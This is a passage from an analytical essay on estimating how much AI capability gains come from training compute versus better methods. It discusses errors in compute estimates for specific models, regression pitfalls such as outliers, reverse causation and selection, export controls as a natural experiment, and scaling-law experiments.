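Choosing the model with the lowest compute estimate at every step also selects for underestimates. Suppose one model reaches a threshold this year and 20 reach it next year, all with the same true compute, and the estimates are typically wrong by a factor of two. The lowest of the 20 estimates will be about 3.6 times too low on average, so the method would find about 3.6-fold progress where there was none. An early version of MIRI's analysis found about 200-fold progress a year, largely because of wrong compute figures for two models, which were later corrected.

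A comparison within one developer avoids some of these problems. Alibaba trained Qwen2.5-72B with about 8.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Qwen3-30B-A3B did better 7.5 months later with 7.8 × 10²³ FLOP. That is an 11-fold reduction in training compute, or 47-fold at an annual rate. But the newer model reasons before it answers, and it produced about seven times as much text on the index's tests. Generating that extra text takes compute each time someone uses the model, which offsets some of the savings in training.

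The author and the critic ended up with fairly similar predictions. For the year to September 2026, the author predicted a 20-fold fall in the compute needed for a score of 65, with an 80% interval from 2-fold to 200-fold, and the critic predicted about a 13-fold fall. Both also distinguish catch-up from efficiency gains at the frontier. A follower can learn from the leader's published methods and outputs, so the compute needed to catch up can fall 20-fold without the leader's own methods improving that much.

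### GPT-4.5 as an endpoint

A single model can also strongly affect a result without moving the regression line much. Mertens and colleagues measured frontier progress from Llama 2 70B to GPT-4.5. GPT-4.5 is one of 809 models in their regression but one of two in that comparison, and OpenAI has not disclosed its training compute.

They entered it at 10^27.6 FLOP, using third-party estimates from the website LifeArchitect. Its owner, Alan D. Thompson (2026), infers the size of undisclosed models from prices, benchmark scores, the chips available to the developer, and rumours. He says a figure of 2 trillion parameters means somewhere between 1 and 3 trillion. An error of that size would matter little here, because halving a model's compute lowers scaling's contribution by only 0.24 log-odds.

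Other estimates differ by far more. Epoch AI lists GPT-4.5 at 6.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about 62 times less. It appears to have inferred this figure from benchmark scores, using the relationship between score and compute in models whose compute is known. If so, the figure is a poor input for a regression of scores on compute, because it was itself derived from scores.

Evidence about hardware avoids this circularity. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 on 40,000 to 100,000 H100 chips for 90 to 165 days. An H100 can do about 10¹⁵ FLOP a second, so at 40% utilisation the run used between 1.2 × 10²⁶ and 5.7 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Even the largest cluster, running for the longest time at full theoretical speed, would have reached only 1.4 × 10²⁷ FLOP, about a third of the regression's figure of 10^27.6. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* gives another reason to doubt that figure.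 On OpenAI's historical trend, GPT-5 would have needed about 10²⁷ FLOP, so 10^27.6 would put GPT-4.5 well above the trend for its successor.

The table recomputes scaling's contribution to the 2.5 gain in log-odds, with the slopes held at their published values.

| Basis for GPT-4.5's compute | FLOP | Contribution of scaling | Share of the gain | Share with the slope for larger models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
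| Third-party estimate | 4.0 × 10²⁷ | 2.9 | 115% | 68% |
| Hardware, high | 5.7 × 10²⁶ | 2.3 | 89% | 52% |
| Hardware, low | 1.2 × 10²⁶ | 1.7 | 68% | 40% |
| Benchmark scores | 6.4 × 10²⁵ | 1.5 | 59% | 35% |

Scaling accounts for a large part of the gain in every row, but the claim that it accounts for all of the gain depends on the highest estimate. Re-estimating the slopes would probably raise the lower rows a little, because GPT-4.5 scored worse than the regression predicted for its supposed compute, which pulled the slope down.

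Mertens and colleagues checked their result by removing the 16 models with LifeArchitect figures. The comparison then ends at DeepSeek V3, an open model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, and scaling contributes 1.5 of a gain of about 1.8. DeepSeek V3's compute also seems to be wrong, so this support for the result may be weaker than it looks. DeepSeek reported that the model has 671 billion parameters, uses 37 billion of them for each token, and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. Multiplying 6 by all 671 billion parameters and by the number of tokens gives 10^25.8 FLOP, exactly the figure in the dataset. The correct calculation uses only the 37 billion active parameters and gives 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, or 10^24.5.

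With that correction and the same slope, scaling contributes about 0.5, and its share of the gain falls from about four-fifths to about a quarter. If other models in the dataset have the same error, the slope would change too, so a quarter isn't reliable either. The published components of this check also add up to 1.2 instead of 1.8, which suggests another mistake in the table. The check is therefore much less reassuring about GPT-4.5 than it first appears.

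### Why deleting outliers can backfire

Models that used an unusual amount of compute for their date are the ones that make it possible to separate the effect of compute from that of time. Deleting them and fitting the line to the rest makes the two effects harder to tell apart.

If every frontier model lies exactly on the trends, any slope from 0 to 20 points per tenfold increase in compute fits equally well. A model released alongside the newest one but trained with a tenth of its compute would narrow this range. If it scored 10 points lower, the slope would be 10, and compute and better methods would each have produced half of the progress. Deleting that model as an outlier would remove the only evidence of how much each contributed.

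Relying on it is risky for the same reason. If unusually good data had raised its score by 5 points, the model would score only 5 points below the newest one. The estimated slope would be 5 instead of 10, and the implied rate of algorithmic progress would rise from 5-fold to 126-fold a year. In a regression that includes the date, a model's leverage depends on how far its compute is from the level predicted from its release date, so a model can have high leverage even if both its compute and its date are ordinary.

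Before removing such a model, an analyst should find out whether its compute figure is wrong, whether the regression leaves out an important input, or whether the model really is more efficient.

DeepSeek-V2 shows the risk of replacing a model's actual compute figure with one inferred from its benchmark scores. The model used about 1.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP, but Epoch AI's method estimated 4.6 × 10²⁴. The estimate was too high because the model performed unusually well for its compute. An analyst who distrusted the true figure and used the estimate instead would have missed the efficiency advantage that made the model informative.

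The 809-model dataset's error for DeepSeek V3 works in the same direction, making the model look about 18 times less efficient than it was. This may help explain why DeepSeek has the smallest estimated advantage of the ten major developers. V3 actually used less than a tenth as much compute as Llama 3.1 405B, so correcting the data makes it more of an outlier.

Part of that advantage is real, since using a small fraction of the parameters for each token saves computation, but part may come from inputs that the compute figure omits. Epoch AI doubts that changes in network design alone could explain the gains between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, and suspects that better data explains much of them. Training on the outputs of stronger models could also have helped, in which case some of the relevant compute was used to train those models.

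GPT-5 is a clearer case of a missing input. It outperformed GPT-4.5 on many useful tasks with less training compute, which Epoch AI attributes to new methods of reinforcement learning for reasoning. In Epoch's illustration, $20 million of initial training plus $2 million of the new reinforcement learning matches the performance of $200 million plus $2 million with the older methods. A regression on total training compute would show a ninefold gain in efficiency but not its source. Developing the new methods also took experiments, and OpenAI's spending on R&D compute was projected to rise from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025.

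A more extreme example is Kimi K2.6, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in April 2026. Thompson lists it with 1 trillion parameters, 32 billion of them active, and 30.5 trillion training tokens. That implies training compute of 5.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, less than a third of Epoch's estimate for GPT-4. Yet it scored 90.5% on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. Grok 3, released 14 months earlier, scored 84.6% and used about 4.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

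Grok 3 used 79 times as much training compute as Kimi K2.6, counting only Kimi K2.6's active parameters. An ordinary error in the token count can't explain this gap, because doubling Kimi K2.6's training tokens would still leave it almost 40-fold. Mistakenly counting all of Kimi K2.6's parameters would raise its estimated compute to 1.8 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and the model would hardly stand out.

The calculation ignores reinforcement learning, synthetic data and reasoning at run time, which could explain more of the gap. But to close the gap through training compute alone, the omitted training would have to be 78 times as large as the training the rule counts. Better methods and data probably explain much of the difference, though the baseline model also has a reputation for inefficiency. The choice of benchmark matters too. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, released the same month and trained with about 9.7 × 10²⁴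 FLOP, nearly equals Kimi K2.6 on GPQA but scores 37.7% against Kimi's 54% on Humanity's Last Exam, a harder set of expert questions.

### Checks to run

The simplest check is to remove each model in turn and refit the regression. For the nine invented models, the slope stays between 9.5 and 10.5. The analyst should report the range across these refits for both the slope and the quantity of interest, such as the yearly multiplier or compute's share of progress. If the result compares two endpoints, it is also worth repeating the comparison with the second-best model of each period.

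Removing one model at a time can miss a problem that several models share. Suppose a developer releases two large, mediocre models, each with log compute of 28 and a score of 60. Adding both to the original nine gives a slope of 5.4, and removing either one raises it only to 6.6. Removing both restores the original slope of 10. Among the original nine, leaving out one developer at a time gives slopes from 7.7 to 11, a much wider range than leaving out one model at a time. This check is especially useful when a developer's models share a recipe, a data source or a doubtful assumption about compute.

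Robust regression reduces the influence of outliers without deleting them, but most versions protect better against surprising scores than against unusual compute. The Theil–Sen method, for example, takes the median of the slopes between all pairs of models. With the cheap, strong model added to the nine, it gives a slope of exactly 10. With the large, mediocre model, it gives 6.7, almost the same as ordinary regression.

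Frontier regression fits the upper edge of the data instead of the middle, which suits questions about the best performance possible at a given amount of compute. One version finds the line closest to the models that has none of them above it. For the nine models, any slope from 5 to 15 fits equally well. Including the large, mediocre model keeps the slope within that range, at 5, but including the strong, low-compute one lowers it to 2. A method that ignores weak models gives more influence to strong ones, including those that look strong only because someone underestimated their compute.

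The analyst should therefore repeat the regression with alternative compute figures. For sparse models, the analyst should check that every entry uses active parameters. For undisclosed models, the analyst should try estimates based on hardware as well as those based on leaks or prices, and exclude any inferred from benchmark scores. Epoch AI found that its benchmark-based estimates were wrong by a factor of 2.2 on average, so making small changes to each figure is a reasonable minimum test. Estimates for GPT-4.5 differ 62-fold, so the analyst should report the result for each one in a separate row.

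## When capability also drives spending

Even with accurate compute figures and no single model dominating the fit, a regression of capability on compute can give the wrong answer. The effect the analyst wants to measure is an arrow on a diagram, running from a developer's compute to the capability of its models. Another arrow runs to capability from the quality of the developer's methods. If there were no other arrows, the regression would recover the effect of compute. There are at least four ways in which the real diagram is more complicated:

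- Capability has an arrow back to compute, because capable models earn revenue and attract investment (reverse causation).
- Methods have an arrow to compute, because developers give the largest runs to methods that looked good in small tests (chosen inputs).
- Compute and capability both have arrows to a box marked "in the dataset", because analysts see only some of the models (selection).
- A rival's compute has an arrow to this developer's capability, because methods and model outputs spread (spillovers).

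### Revenue buys compute

OpenAI's finance chief describes the feedback loop openly. Friar (2026), in *A business that scales with the value of intelligence*, writes that compute produces stronger models, stronger models bring in users, and the revenue pays for the next round of compute. She measures compute by the electrical power of the data centres OpenAI uses:

| Year | Compute (gigawatts) | Annualised revenue (billions of dollars) |
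|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 0.2 | 2 |
| 2024 | 0.6 | 6 |
| 2025 | about 1.9 | more than 20 |

Friar takes the close match as a sign that more compute would have brought in customers faster. But the two columns would match just as well if OpenAI bought compute in proportion to its revenue.

Anthropic's figures give more detail on the timing. Its revenue rose from $386 million in 2024 to $4.59 billion in 2025 and $16.29 billion in the first half of 2026, according to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic's IPO*. In April 2026, Anthropic (2026) reported that annualised revenue had passed $30 billion, up from about $9 billion at the end of 2025, and announced its largest compute commitment to date in the same statement. In May, the company raised $65 billion from investors, partly to buy more compute (Anthropic, 2026). Tom's Hardware reports that its minimum purchase commitments grew from about $55 billion to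 $265.6 billion in the first half of 2026.

Much of that money pays for chips that will arrive in 2027 or later. Anthropic had booked most of the compute it was already using long in advance, so that compute did not respond to demand in the same way. In the second quarter of 2026, the company's revenue rose 1,368% from a year earlier and its compute costs rose 300%, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing opens the books*. Capability therefore has a weak effect on compute within a quarter but a strong one over two or three years, the timescale of most datasets on AI progress.

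A simple model shows how much this can matter. Suppose that

capability = β × log compute + quality of methods

log compute = γ × capability + other funding

where "other funding" covers reasons for having compute that are unrelated to the developer's methods, such as a rich parent company. If the analyst compares many developers after the loop has settled down, the regression gives

estimated slope = (β × V_F + γ × V_M) / (V_F + γ² × V_M)

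where V_F is the variance of other funding and V_M is the variance of the quality of methods. Let the true slope β be 10 points per tenfold increase in compute, and let 10 extra points of capability allow a developer to double its compute, so γ is 0.03. If methods typically differ by 5 points and other funding by a factor of two, the estimated slope is 14.7.

If the frontier gains 14 points a year while compute grows 5-fold, that error would cut the implied rate of algorithmic progress from 5-fold to 1.8-fold a year. The bias shrinks when compute varies more for unrelated reasons. If other funding typically differed by a factor of ten, the estimated slope would be 10.5.

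### Developers choose which methods to scale up

Reverse causation takes time, but a similar bias can arise in a single round of training. Suppose a developer tests two methods on small models and finds that one adds 5 more points to a model's score than the other. It then trains one model with the better method using 10²⁶ FLOP and another with the other method using 10²⁵. The larger model scores 15 points more, 10 from compute and 5 from the method, but a regression of score on compute attributes all 15 to compute. Comparing only models from the same developer doesn't remove this bias, because the developer gave more compute to the model with the better method.

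Marschak and Andrews (1944), in *Random Simultaneous Equations and the Theory of Production*, raised this problem for production functions, which relate a firm's output to its inputs. A firm's managers know more about its productivity than the economist can see, and they choose inputs accordingly. A productive firm tends to hire more workers, so the economist credits the workers with some of the output that came from higher productivity. The online textbook chapter *Production Functions and Productivity* calls this transmission bias. When firms have one input they can adjust freely, the bias makes that input look more effective than it is.

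In an extreme case, the regression provides no information about the input's effect. Suppose a firm's revenue equals its productivity times its compute raised to the power b, where b is less than 1, and all firms pay the same price for compute. A firm maximises its profit by spending a fraction b of its revenue on compute. Revenue is then proportional to compute across firms, so a regression of log revenue on log compute has a slope of 1 whether b is 0.3 or 0.8.

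Hoch (1958) found a version of this with several inputs, showing that the estimated elasticities tend to add up to about one regardless of their true sum. An elasticity is the percentage change in output from a 1% change in an input. Friar's figures for OpenAI, a 10-fold rise in revenue and a 9.5-fold rise in compute, give a slope of 1.02. OpenAI isn't maximising its current profit, but any rule that ties compute to revenue would produce much the same slope.

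Hoch also described a model without the bias, in which firms choose their inputs before learning what will make them unusually productive. For an AI developer, good luck during a large training run would not bias the regression, but a promising small test beforehand would, because the developer could respond by changing how much it spends on the run.

The bias can also make the estimated slope too low. This happens if developers use extra compute to make up for inefficient methods, as many people suspect of Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3, because larger training runs then tend to use worse methods.

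### Which models enter the data

A model usually enters a dataset only if its developer released it, someone tested it, and someone can estimate its training compute. In an invented example, three models are trained at each of 10²⁴, 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ FLOP, one with a weak method, one with an average method and one with a strong method. Each step up in method adds 10 points to the score, and so does each tenfold increase in compute. The scores are 30, 40 and 50 at 10²⁴ FLOP; 40, 50 and 60 at 10²⁵; and 50, 60 and 70 at 10²⁶.

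| Models in the dataset | Estimated points per tenfold compute |
|---|---|
| All nine | 10 |
| Only those scoring 50 or more, because developers don't release the rest | 5 |
| Only those scoring 60 or less, because developers hide the compute of the best | 7.7 |

With a release threshold of 50, the only small model in the data has an unusually good method, so small models look better than they typically are.

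Selection can also create a correlation between compute and capability when compute has no effect. Suppose cheap and expensive models are each equally likely to score 40, 50 or 60. If a developer releases all its cheap models but cancels any expensive one that scores below 50, the released cheap models average 50 and the released expensive ones average 55, only because the expensive models that scored 40 are missing.

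Data on countries have similar gaps. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) estimates that its database covers only 10% to 20% of China's AI computing performance. China stopped submitting machines to the Top500 ranking of supercomputers in 2022, and the paper suggests that owners became more secretive because announcements had often led to US restrictions. The database's coverage has stayed fairly steady, so growing secrecy probably hasn't created a false trend, but the machines it includes may still be unrepresentative.

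### One developer's compute, another's capability

Spillovers come from papers, openly released models and distillation, which means training a model on a stronger one's outputs. Suppose a leader uses ten times as much compute as a follower, and this alone would put it 10 points ahead. If distilling the leader's model adds 6 points to the follower's score, the gap shrinks to 4, and an analyst comparing the two companies would estimate a slope of 4 points per tenfold increase in compute. But the leader's compute raised its own score by 10 points and the follower's by 6.

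If the regression also includes the calendar year, the year effect absorbs benefits that reach all developers at once. The analyst may then call those benefits algorithmic progress, even though one company's compute produced them.

These exchanges are common between the United States and China. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues, 2026) shows that software developers in each country widely adopt the other's open models, and that company researchers in each country cite them. US patents hardly ever mention Chinese models, so an analyst who measured spillovers through patents would miss most of this activity.

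### A tenth of the investment

*How China gets better bang for its buck than America in AI* (Hindustan Times, August 2026) reported that China's technology giants were forecast to invest less than a tenth as much in data centres that year as their American counterparts, whose spending might exceed $740 billion. Yet K3, a model from the Beijing start-up Moonshot AI, was 95% as capable as Anthropic's Fable 5 on widely used benchmarks and 70% cheaper to use. One could conclude that most of the American spending had little effect on capability.

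The article offers several explanations, which have different implications for the effect of compute:

| Explanation | What it would mean |
|---|---|
| Land, some equipment and labour cost less in China | The gap in compute is smaller than the gap in spending |
| The investment figures miss some Chinese AI spending | The gap in inputs is smaller than it looks |
| Chinese developers distil American models | American compute also raises Chinese capability |
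| Chinese developers put more effort into efficiency | Better methods partly make up for less compute |
| Export controls, weak demand and wary investors hold back spending | This explains the low spending but not the small capability gap |

The article says that costs, distillation, uncounted spending and efficiency can't fully explain how China achieves similar results for so much less, so it also considers chip restrictions, demand and investors. But these last three factors mostly explain why China spends so little. Understanding how compute affects capability still requires explaining why Chinese models perform similarly despite the lower spending.

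Part of the answer may be that the gap isn't surprisingly small. With a slope of 10 points per tenfold increase in compute, a model otherwise identical to GPT-5 but trained with a tenth of the compute would score 140 on Epoch's index, or 93% of GPT-5's 150. But the percentage means little because the index's zero point is arbitrary. Subtracting 100 from both scores would leave the 10-point gap unchanged but lower the percentage to 80%.

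The comparison also mixes units by setting investment by a country's largest technology companies against the score of one start-up's model. American investment includes money that did not produce a leading model. *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* judged in spring 2026 that only five companies had been able to spend enough for a cutting-edge model, and that Meta, xAI and Google were not getting results to match.

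Much of the investment also pays for serving users, which benchmark scores don't measure. Hindustan Times reported that K3 had a long waiting list and that some video clips from ByteDance's model took ten hours to process. China's low investment may therefore reduce access to its models more than it lowers their scores.

Comparisons between individual companies can be just as uneven. Allen pointed out in *Written Testimony* to a committee of the US House of Representatives that DeepSeek's widely quoted training cost of about $5 million left out hundreds of earlier experiments and the later fine-tuning. Comparing that figure with an American company's total development budget makes DeepSeek look far more efficient than it was.

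### Fixed effects and lagged inputs

Developer fixed effects remove a company's constant advantages, but using them requires assuming that changes in its other advantages are unrelated to changes in its compute. That is doubtful at the frontier. *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* describes OpenAI as the leader for three years, Anthropic as ahead by early 2026, and the two as roughly level a few months later. Changes like these affect revenue and investment, and therefore compute.

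Fixed effects also have a drawback. Griliches and Mairesse, in *Production Functions*, concluded that economists trying to escape the problem Marschak and Andrews had raised were relying on "thinner and thinner slices of data" and making other problems worse. For AI, fixed effects leave only each developer's departures from its own average, and errors in the compute estimates can make up a large part of those departures.

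Analysts can also use lagged inputs, such as the compute a developer ordered before it knew how good its next models would be. Long contracts help, since Anthropic couldn't have booked its 2025 capacity in response to its 2026 revenue. But the analyst still has to assume that buyers did not foresee their later success. Lagging also leaves some bias because a company with a good team last year usually has a good team this year. If 80% of a developer's advantage in methods carries over each year, a one-year lag removes only a fifth of the bias.

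Contracts also allow quick adjustments. Friar says OpenAI commits capital in stages as demand appears, and Anthropic buys short-term capacity when demand exceeds its supply. An analyst would therefore need the dates of the orders as well as the compute used each year.

### Are export controls a natural experiment?

The most convincing remedy would be an outside shock that changed some developers' compute for reasons unrelated to how good they were. Economists call this an instrument. Suppose a chip factory has an accident, and the developers it supplies get a tenth of the compute they expected. If their next models score 10 points lower than those of comparable developers, the effect of a tenfold increase in compute is 10 points. This works only if the shock changes compute, isn't related to other causes of capability, and affects capability only through compute.

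US export controls look like a candidate. The United States restricted sales of advanced chips to China in October 2022 and tightened the rules in 2023 and 2024, which probably reduced Chinese developers' compute. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a think tank that supports the controls, argues that weaker domestic chips force Chinese firms to use more hardware and power for the same performance (FDD (2025)).

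The size of the reduction is much less clear. *Whack-a-Chip* (2024) found that major Chinese firms were still getting restricted chips, and Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) describes reports of widespread smuggling, allegedly through countries such as Malaysia and Singapore. The rules also keep changing. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) reports that in January 2026 the US government replaced its presumption against exporting Nvidia's H200 and less advanced chips to China with case-by-case review. Beijing has also discouraged firms from buying Nvidia chips they are still allowed to have. Without good data on Chinese compute, an analyst can't tell how large the shock was in any given year.

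The controls are also related to other causes of capability, since Washington targeted China because it was the main competitor in AI. Policy can respond directly to capability, too. In 2026 the US government required a licence to export the Mythos and Fable models themselves, as *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) recounts. A before-and-after comparison is also difficult because OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, a month after the first chip controls, and AI investment surged.

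Some arguments for the controls rely on the same correlation the experiment would need to test. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) cites a correlation of over 95% between compute and benchmark performance as evidence that restricting compute would substantially limit capabilities. Reverse causation and developers' choice of inputs could both inflate that correlation, although there are other good reasons to think compute matters.

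The third condition is the hardest to meet, because firms that lose access to an input often change how they work. The best evidence comes from an earlier policy, a 2007 US rule that restricted exports to China of goods with both civilian and military uses. *Export Controls and Innovation in Sanctioned Countries* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) studied its effects on firms. The US government had proposed to restrict 77 categories of products but dropped 18 after a review, so the researchers could compare firms that had imported restricted goods with firms that had imported only the dropped ones.

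Affected firms' imports of the restricted goods from the United States fell by 89.5%. Their R&D spending rose by 49.1% and their patent applications by 41.3%, including applications unrelated to the restricted goods. The study shows that export controls can affect innovation in ways other than depriving firms of an input, though the 2007 rule wasn't about AI and more patents don't necessarily mean better products.

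Something similar may have happened in AI. Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* argues that scarce compute pushed Chinese engineers to innovate. Jin and colleagues found that after the 2022 controls, Chinese research shifted towards compressing models and running them more cheaply. They also counted forks, the copies developers make of a software project to modify it. Around major US policy events, weekly forks rose by 0.143 per project for Chinese language-model projects and by 0.012 for American ones. These are associations, and Chinese research might have shifted this way anyway.

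If the controls do encourage efficiency, using them as an instrument would understate the direct effect of compute. Suppose a tenfold cut in compute would lower scores by 10 points on its own, but engineers respond with better methods that recover 4 points. Scores fall by 6, and the analyst concludes that ten times more compute raises scores by only 6 points. That might be a fair estimate of the policy's total effect on capability, but the direct effect of compute is 10 points.

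No published study appears to have used the chip controls as an instrument for compute to estimate its effect on model capability. *Effects of U.S. Export Controls on Chinese Firms* (Albertson, Howard and Sarzosa, 2026) compares firms that became subject to controls with firms that did not, but it measures financial performance. A similar study of AI developers would also have to account for spillovers, because unrestricted developers can use methods that restricted ones invent.

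General chip shortages have a different weakness. Todd notes in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the price of renting AI chips rose 30% in four months of 2026, after years of falling by about 30% a year. He says one cause may be demand for Anthropic's coding tools. If so, capable models caused the shortage, and it isn't an outside shock. A construction delay at one data centre would be a better instrument, provided the tenant hadn't chosen a risky builder because it was short of money.

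### What would happen if compute stopped growing?

A slowdown in all compute would slow capability progress directly, and it may also slow the search for better methods by limiting experiments. A regression that credits 7 of the frontier's 14 points a year to better methods would leave out the second effect, because it treats those 7 points as independent of compute.

Whitfill and colleagues model this with a standard equation from growth economics, which can be written as

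yearly growth of efficiency = k × E^λ / A^d

Here E is experiment compute, A is algorithmic efficiency, and k is a constant. The exponent λ measures how much extra experiments help, and d measures how much harder new ideas become to find as methods improve. If experiment compute grows steadily, the two effects eventually balance, and efficiency grows λ/d times as fast as compute.

If experiment compute stops growing, existing compute still produces new methods, but each further percentage gain in A becomes harder as A rises, so progress is no longer exponential. For example, if d equals 1 and efficiency is tripling every year when compute stops growing, efficiency rises only 4.3-fold over the next three years, rather than 27-fold. This is because the same experiments add the same absolute amount each year instead of the same percentage.

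Whitfill and colleagues forecast longer delays for more demanding milestones, because more of the time needed to reach them falls after the slowdown begins. In their main forecast, they assume that each tenfold increase in training compute multiplies the time horizon by the same factor. In an appendix, they allow for diminishing returns, for which their data on Llama and Qwen models provide weak evidence. The delay in reaching week-long tasks at 50% reliability then rises from two years to seven.

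The forecasts depend heavily on the assumption that experiments are the bottleneck. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology surveyed more than 400 AI researchers, and more of them named talent than compute as an important factor in their projects' success. Most AI researchers don't work on frontier models, so the results may have little bearing on OpenAI or Anthropic. Chatham House argues that developers increasingly improve models through better algorithms and cheaper ways of running them instead of raw computing power. That would soften a slowdown only if developers can keep finding such improvements without more experiments.

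Past trends can't show how much compute growth contributed to capability growth. Whitfill and colleagues forecast time horizons by multiplying future compute growth by the past ratio of time-horizon growth to compute growth. This ratio is easy to calculate because OpenAI's time horizons and compute both grew at roughly constant rates between 2018 and 2025. But their model assumes that compute growth caused all of the growth in time horizons, either directly or through better algorithms. If some improvements would have come anyway, from researchers' ideas or other companies' discoveries, the model overestimates how long a slowdown in compute growth would delay progress.

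Reverse causation could make the delays longer. The forecast takes OpenAI's spending plans as of 2025 as given, although they depend on future revenue. If slower progress disappointed customers and investors, OpenAI might have to cut those plans, which would slow progress further.

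## What controlled experiments add

An AI developer can train a model, then train it again with ten times the compute and the same architecture, code and source of data, whereas an economist can't rerun a country's last decade with ten times the capital. Such experiments remove two of the main problems with aggregate data, reverse causation and selection. The researcher sets the compute, so the model's success can't have influenced it, and every run can be included in the dataset, however bad its score.

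Scaling-law experiments vary the compute used with a fixed training recipe, while ablations remove or swap one component of the recipe at fixed compute. Both can need little compute if the models are small. For *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues ran their final experiments in three days on eight V100s, Nvidia chips two generations older than the H100.

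### How a scaling-law experiment works

The researcher trains models of many sizes with one recipe and measures each model's loss, or error in predicting the next word, on text it has not seen. The researcher then takes the lowest loss reached at each amount of compute and fits a curve:

loss = E + A × C^(−α)

Here C is training compute. E is the irreducible loss, which even a perfect model would have because text is partly unpredictable. The exponent α determines how fast the rest of the loss falls as compute increases.

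Gundlach and colleagues fitted this curve to transformers with 1.6 million to 29 million parameters. They tuned the learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes the model, separately for each architecture. With E set to 1.9, they found an A of 86.2 and an α of 0.093. Ten times more compute therefore reduces the reducible loss by 19% (10^(−0.093) ≈ 0.81).

That number is the direct effect of training compute on loss for one recipe, and it may not hold for others. Hoffmann and colleagues found an exponent of 0.154, which implies a 30% reduction, using different data and a different way of splitting text into tokens.

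### When a controlled study confounds its inputs

The best-known disagreement between scaling-law experiments was over whether to use a fixed amount of compute to train a larger model on less text or a smaller model on more. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI recommended using most of any increase in compute to make the model larger. With ten times the compute, the model should have 5.4 times as many parameters and train on 1.9 times as many tokens.

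*Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann et al., 2022) reports DeepMind experiments that varied model size and the amount of training data. It concludes that when compute grows tenfold, both should grow by about the same factor, roughly 3.2. The researchers tested this by training Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, which outperformed DeepMind's earlier 280-billion-parameter model, Gopher, with about the same training compute.

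The two rules differ greatly for large runs. At 10²³ FLOP, Kaplan's formula gives about 220 billion parameters and 75 billion tokens. Hoffmann's rule of thumb of 20 tokens per parameter gives 29 billion parameters and 580 billion tokens.

Hoffmann and colleagues blamed the learning rate. Developers usually lower it over the course of a run, and Kaplan's team had used the same schedule for short and long runs, so the short ones ended before the rate had come down. In *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (2024), Porian and colleagues reproduced Kaplan's result and then corrected its possible causes one at a time. They found that three things mattered:

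- Kaplan's team had left the model's final layer out of its compute count, and that layer takes up a large part of the computation in a small model.
- The warm-up, an opening phase in which the learning rate rises, was too long for small models.
- The team had not tuned the optimiser, the procedure that adjusts the model's parameters, separately for each size.

With these corrected, the results agreed closely with those of Hoffmann and colleagues, so their rule was right. Their explanation was apparently wrong, because changing how the learning rate declined was not essential.

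Kaplan's team set every input itself, but its experiments still had a confounder. The team kept the training settings constant, and those settings suited some model sizes better than others, so tuning quality changed with model size. Experimenters can avoid this by tuning each model separately, but that multiplies the number of runs and soon becomes too expensive for large models.

### Looking for a 22,000-fold gain

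Gundlach and colleagues compared the 22,000-fold efficiency gain implied by Ho and colleagues' regression with experiments on the innovations of 2012 to 2023.

The first experiments were ablations on a transformer with 3.6 million parameters. Each replaced one modern component to measure how much more compute the altered model needed to reach a loss of 5.3, the lowest level that all the versions could reach.

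| Change to the transformer | Compute multiplier |
|---|---|
| Rescaling signals before each block of the network instead of after it | 1.87 |
| The AdamW optimiser instead of the older SGD | 1.67 |
| Rotary instead of sinusoidal encoding of word positions | 1.44 |
| The SwiGLU activation function instead of GeLU | 1.17 |
| A simpler way of rescaling signals (RMSNorm) | 1.09 |
| A better learning-rate schedule | less than 1.05 |

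Multiplying the separate estimates, including the switch from the LSTM to an early transformer, gives a 21.7-fold gain in efficiency. But when the team compared an LSTM directly with a modern transformer, the gain was only 7.9-fold. Four of the later improvements were expected to multiply efficiency by 3.55 but multiplied it by only 1.33. An ablation removes one part from a design whose other parts were chosen to work with it, so the loss can exceed what that part originally contributed. Combining ablation results is therefore like calculating a Shapley decomposition in which every input comes last.

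The team did not test every innovation. It used other studies to estimate gains of about 2-fold from mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token, about 3-fold from better datasets, and about 1.6-fold from better ways of splitting text into tokens. Including these raises the total gain from 7.9-fold to 76-fold, which still leaves a 290-fold gap.

The scaling experiments closed most of the gap. The exponent α was 0.067 for an LSTM, 0.089 for an early transformer and 0.093 for a modern one, so the transformer's advantage grows with compute. At 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, the compute the paper uses for 2023, the extrapolated gain from switching to transformers built by Kaplan's rule is 352-fold. Moving from Kaplan's rule to Hoffmann's adds a factor of 3.7, and improvements that help about equally at every scale add a factor of 2.6. These gains multiply to about 3,360,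 and the first two changes account for 88% of that on a log scale.

That leaves a factor of 6.5 unexplained. Over the same eleven years, a 3,360-fold gain is 2.1-fold a year and a 22,000-fold gain is 2.5-fold, so the annual rates are fairly close. But this agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because the extrapolation is very sensitive to the difference between the two exponents. Changing that difference by 25% in either direction, while keeping the loss at 10¹⁶ FLOP as measured, gives totals from 485 to 35,860.

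The comparison may also be unfair to the LSTM, because researchers have spent years learning how to scale transformers and very little time on scaling LSTMs. Better tuning could narrow the gap, as it did between Kaplan's and Hoffmann's results. The team did test a two-layer LSTM, which performed worse than the one-layer version.

### Why the gain depends on scale

The table compares the fitted curves for the LSTM and the modern transformer. The last column shows how many times more compute the LSTM would need to match the transformer. Only the first two rows fall within the range that the experiments tested.

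| Training compute (FLOP) | Transformer's loss | LSTM's loss | Extra compute the LSTM needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁵ | 5.37 | 5.82 | 6× |
| 10¹⁷ | 4.16 | 4.78 | 37× |
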